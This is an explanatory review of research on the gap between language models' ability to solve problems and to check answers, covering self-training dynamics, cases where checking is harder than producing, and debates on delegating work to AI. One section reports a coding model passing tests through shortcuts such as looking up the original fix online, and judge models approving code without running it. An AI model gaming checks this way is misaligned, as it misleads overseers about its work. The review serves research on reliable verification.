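Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how the gap changes as a model trains on its own selected answers. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of an answer, so lower is better. Uₛ is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer and Uᵥ that of an answer the model has selected from several. The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and the model assumes that the gap drives improvement in both:

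dUₛ/dt = −α · E(G)

dUᵥ/dt = −β · E(G)

The solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β), and E grows with the gap. Sun and colleagues approximate E by a straight line, kG − b, which gives

G(t) ≈ (G₀ − b/k) · exp(−k(α − β)t) + b/k

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially toward b/k. In one experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per epoch (a round of training), so the gap's distance from b/k halved about every 2.8 epochs.

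The equations describe the training curve but are not derived from how neural networks learn. Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training with Phi-4-mini, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This fit is only limited support for the equations, because an exponential with a free starting point, rate and limit can fit most curves that level off smoothly.

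The paper also concludes that the gap may settle above zero, but this result comes from the straight-line approximation. Under its original assumptions, E is zero when there is no gap and increases as the gap grows, so any positive gap must keep shrinking toward zero. For example, if E were G², where G is the gap, a straight line fitted at the starting point would put the limit at half the initial gap, while the exact solution would slowly approach zero.

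The measure of ability is also a problem. After dropping the answers it scores poorly, the verifier picks the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so Uᵥ would tend to be lower than Uₛ even if the verdicts were worthless. The selected answers were also more accurate than ordinary ones. This is better evidence that selection helped, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verdicts and how much from the probabilities.

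The most relevant experiment for reasoning models compared three versions of one small model. The first had only basic fine-tuning after pretraining, the second also had extra pretraining on mathematics, and the third had reinforcement learning as well. The first had the largest initial gap and improved fastest, and the third improved slowest. This fits the idea that earlier training had already closed much of the gap. But reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied, which would shrink a gap measured by uncertainty even if the model's judgement had not changed.

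Neither theory directly describes how developers usually train reasoning models on mathematics. That training rewards answers that match a known solution, whereas self-training rewards answers that the model itself accepts. Training on known solutions can still close the gap, because a model that learns to check and revise while answering earns more reward. The first and third explanations would then describe the same change, in which training makes checking part of producing the answer.

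### Can other models or new training reopen the gap?

A model that has stopped improving from training on answers it selected itself can still learn from another model's answers. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected training answers with answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this raised final accuracy over self-training alone by an average of 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. All these accuracies were measured on the training problems.

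Gains from other models can also level off. Feng and colleagues trained three small models together. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as a reference for how strongly to update the others. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems. The gap with the best available verifier, usually another model, shrank by 26–40%, and the improvement leveled off over five epochs.

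Another approach is to explicitly train one model both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual method, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model for doing either task correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), each verification example consists of a problem, a solution the model wrote, and a label showing whether the solution's answer matches the reference. The model is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the label.

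Rewarding a model for accurate verdicts should make it better at checking answers, but this reopens the gap between checking and solving only if checking improves more. The model may also use its improved judgement while answering, which would close the gap again. The title of *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* suggests this kind of transfer. Better solving after joint training is therefore not evidence of a larger gap. Testing for one requires filtering the trained model's new answers by its own verdicts and measuring whether accuracy rises further.

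The mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the training examples also matters. If 80% of the model's solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts them all gets 80% of the available reward without learning to find errors. DeepSeekMath-V2's verdicts on its own olympiad proofs are the best sign so far that special training can make a separate check informative again.

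## When is checking harder than producing?

If a problem has only one right answer, checking a proposed answer should take little more work than solving the problem, because the checker can solve it and compare. Checking can take much more work when many answers are acceptable, because the producer can choose an easy case while the checker has to judge whatever answer it is given.

*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes how checking can be harder than producing for formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. A producer can apply the rules at random and soon get a valid string, but a checker must work out whether the rules could have produced the particular string it receives. When the string must also express a particular meaning or fit other constraints, producing it can be as hard as checking it, or harder.

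### Claims about every possible input

Suppose a programmer writes this Java method to remove the minus sign from any negative whole number:

```
int size(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

A Java integer of this type lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The method works for every input except the lowest, where the correct result, 2,147,483,648, is just outside the range and wraps around to a negative number. A checker who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of finding the bug.

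A single failing input disproves the claim that nothing breaks the method, and running the method once on that input confirms the failure. To confirm the claim by testing, the checker would have to try all 4.3 billion inputs. A computer can do that, but a method that takes two such inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The claim that a plan is the shortest possible has the same form, because it is true only if every other plan is at least as long.

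A proof can replace the tests, and for a method this simple the proof is only a few lines long. But no procedure can prove every correct program correct, so a checker who receives only the code may have to work out a proof without help.

### Information that only the producer has

Suppose the task is to name a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The producer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them and answers 8,051. A checker who sees only 8,051 has to look for the factors, and trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to find 83. With much larger primes, the multiplication is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the factors.

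When the task is to find a number's factors, checking is easier than producing, because one multiplication confirms the answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Whether checking is harder than producing depends on whether the checker gets the factors, so a producer can make the check easy by providing the factors along with the product.

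A language model can lose information in the same way when it checks its own work. If the verification prompt contains only the final answer, the model no longer has the reasoning it wrote to reach that answer.

### Wentworth's argument and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the idea that checking is generally easier than producing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to this point. He says Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make it workable to delegate tasks.

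Wentworth argues that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ is little evidence about problems outside it. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually halts. This is easy, for instance by writing a program that prints one word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

One reply is that this argument compares producing an easy program with checking an arbitrary one. The program that prints one word is also easy to check. Someone who delegates the task can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it halts. This works well with a cooperative producer. It is less reassuring if the producer is looking for a program that seems to halt but doesn't, because the checker then has to catch every such program.

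Jan Leike defends the view that evaluation is easier than generation in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code. But if a second language model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. They then check several claims about particular lines instead of one claim about the whole program. Checking is hard again when the second model reports no bugs, because the person has to judge whether it would have found a bug that was there.

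Another reply is that checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A buyer may miss a hidden fault in a refrigerator, but building a better refrigerator would be much harder than finding the fault. That seems right, though a check can take far less work than production and still be too unreliable to use as a filter.

### When the standard is unclear

Suppose a user asks for a list of composers sorted by surname. Ludwig van Beethoven could go under B or V. A model can quickly write either list, and a program can confirm that each follows its sorting rule, but nothing in the list shows which order the user wanted.

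Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that problems of this kind have made work harder to check than to produce for coding agents, which are models that edit and run code with little supervision. Tests, scoring guides and judge models only approximate what people want, and people often can't fully specify what they want until a bad result shows them what they left out. The team wants a verifier to be easy enough to run in training, reflect the user's intent, and hold up when a model learns to exploit it. By the team's account, most verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests, for example, are easy to run and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants.

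Human experts are too slow and expensive to judge everything. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, reports that human verdicts are the closest to the intended task but expensive, so researchers use them to train cheaper verifiers.

The Qwen Team's clearest evidence comes from training a model to repair software. The model earned a reward when its repair passed the tests, but it could also pass them by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The team trained a second version with a monitor that reviewed each attempt and lowered the reward for suspected shortcuts. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The first column of figures is the sum of the other two.

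| Training | Passed the tests | Passed with no flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

The version trained without the monitor scores better on the tests, but it solved far fewer problems without a flagged shortcut. The monitor used in training also supplied the labels in the last two columns. If the version trained with the monitor learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, its 60.5% is too high.

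The Qwen Team used language models to judge whole programs written from a description. Early versions of the judge often approved plausible code without running it, and some repaired the code before scoring it. With better instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best of up to four programs for 70.4% of tasks. The team defined "best" by the original project's tests, so this figure measures agreement with those tests, which are themselves a proxy for program quality.

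The paper also cites Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. The theorem gives the argument only limited support, because it doesn't stop anyone from checking a particular program and doesn't concern unclear wishes. The experiments show that imperfect verifiers can mislead training, but they don't compare a model's accuracy at solving and checking the same tasks, so they don't measure whether checking has become the harder of the two.

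### Wei's conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) acknowledges that checking can be easier than producing, about as hard, or harder, depending on the task. A Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. His most extreme case is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose but years to test.

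Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and gives five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

These conditions describe the verifier available to whoever trains the model. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or good tests, can make checking easier. A model checking its own answer usually has neither. A competition problem can therefore meet his conditions during training even if the model has no easy way to check its own answer.

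His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and most of them are easy to verify. But he says nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and "proportional" is a guess.

In two of his examples, the difficulty of checking also depends on what the checker has to establish. He says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that photos load, but can't see whether some request exposes private messages. His other example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. A program can easily confirm that one arrangement fits in a smaller hexagon than another, which is enough to guide a search. But proving that a hexagon is the smallest possible requires showing that no arrangement fits in a smaller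 one.

### The Generative AI Paradox

Some experiments seemed to show that models could write text they did not understand. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and commonsense questions. The models wrote answers, which people judged, and also had to choose the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those 10.

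GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options summarized unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. To make the harder options, West and colleagues changed up to two names or other details in an article and had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. People had written the correct summaries, so a preference for its own style may also have lowered GPT-4's score.

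West and colleagues also asked models about text the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered a question about it by saying that one of them had sketched it once. In the larger tests, people answered questions about the models' text more accurately than the models did.

The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't imply that checking was harder than producing for the models themselves. In the image tests, Midjourney produced a suitable image for 63–85% of prompts, depending on the set, with four attempts at each. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, chose the right one of two images 82–85% of the time. People chose better than OpenCLIP, but OpenCLIP's score was higher than Midjourney's on three of the four sets. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, though, because guessing between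 two images would be right half the time.

When a task had precise rules, GPT-4 was often better at checking its own text than at writing it. One task asked for a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in set positions, which takes planning to write but only counting to check.

Later results suggest that the poor checking was partly due to the limits of 2023 models. GPT-5, for example, judged simple plans almost perfectly. But plausible wrong options are still harder to reject, as Davidson and colleagues found when they tested GPT 5.4 on hit songs.

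### Can the direction be predicted?

Several features of a task might predict whether checking will help, but researchers have rarely varied one while keeping the rest of the task the same.

| Feature | Closest experiment | Evidence from comparing tasks or models |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate that shortens the check | Giving a judge the reference solution | Larger gains on Sudoku and 3SAT than on most knowledge questions |
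| Local checks, each able to expose an error | None found | The same comparison |
| Number of steps that depend on earlier ones | None found that changed only this | Self-critique recovered less of the possible gain on larger planning problems |
| Dependence on stored knowledge | Changing how often a model saw a fact; removing the rules from a prompt | Almost no gain on trivia |
| Independence from how the model found the answer | Hiding the draft during chain-of-verification | Verifiers accepted more errors from solvers whose solutions resembled their own |

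The role of stored knowledge has the best experimental support, which comes from models that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts. But the researchers proposed the answers themselves, so the result doesn't show when a model can filter answers it produced. Bohnet and colleagues removed the Blocksworld rules from the prompt, which is a weaker test because the model had probably seen those rules in training.

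The evidence on certificates is weaker. The Qwen Team asked a judge whether the tests for a coding task matched its instructions, with and without the reference solution. The judge recognized 79% of the well-matched tasks without the solution and 87% with it. But the published percentages are consistent with a set of 47 well-matched tasks. If so, the judge approved four more well-matched tasks when it had the solution, but also three more mismatched ones, so it may have just become more lenient.

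Hiding the draft in chain-of-verification improved the results, but the check still drew on the same memory as the draft.

Even a reliable list of features would describe what a competent checker could do, which may differ from what a particular model does. Graph coloring has almost every feature that favors checking, yet GPT-4's short verdicts on it were useless. On the Game of 24, GPT-4's verdicts on the same task became much more accurate when it reasoned first.

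Some of the missing experiments would be easy to run. Researchers could vary the number of steps by padding valid and invalid plans with pairs of actions that cancel out, such as picking up a block and putting it back. This would lengthen the check without changing the starting state, the goal or the verdict. They could vary the certificate by asking a model whether a number is the product of exactly two primes, and giving it the factors only half the time.
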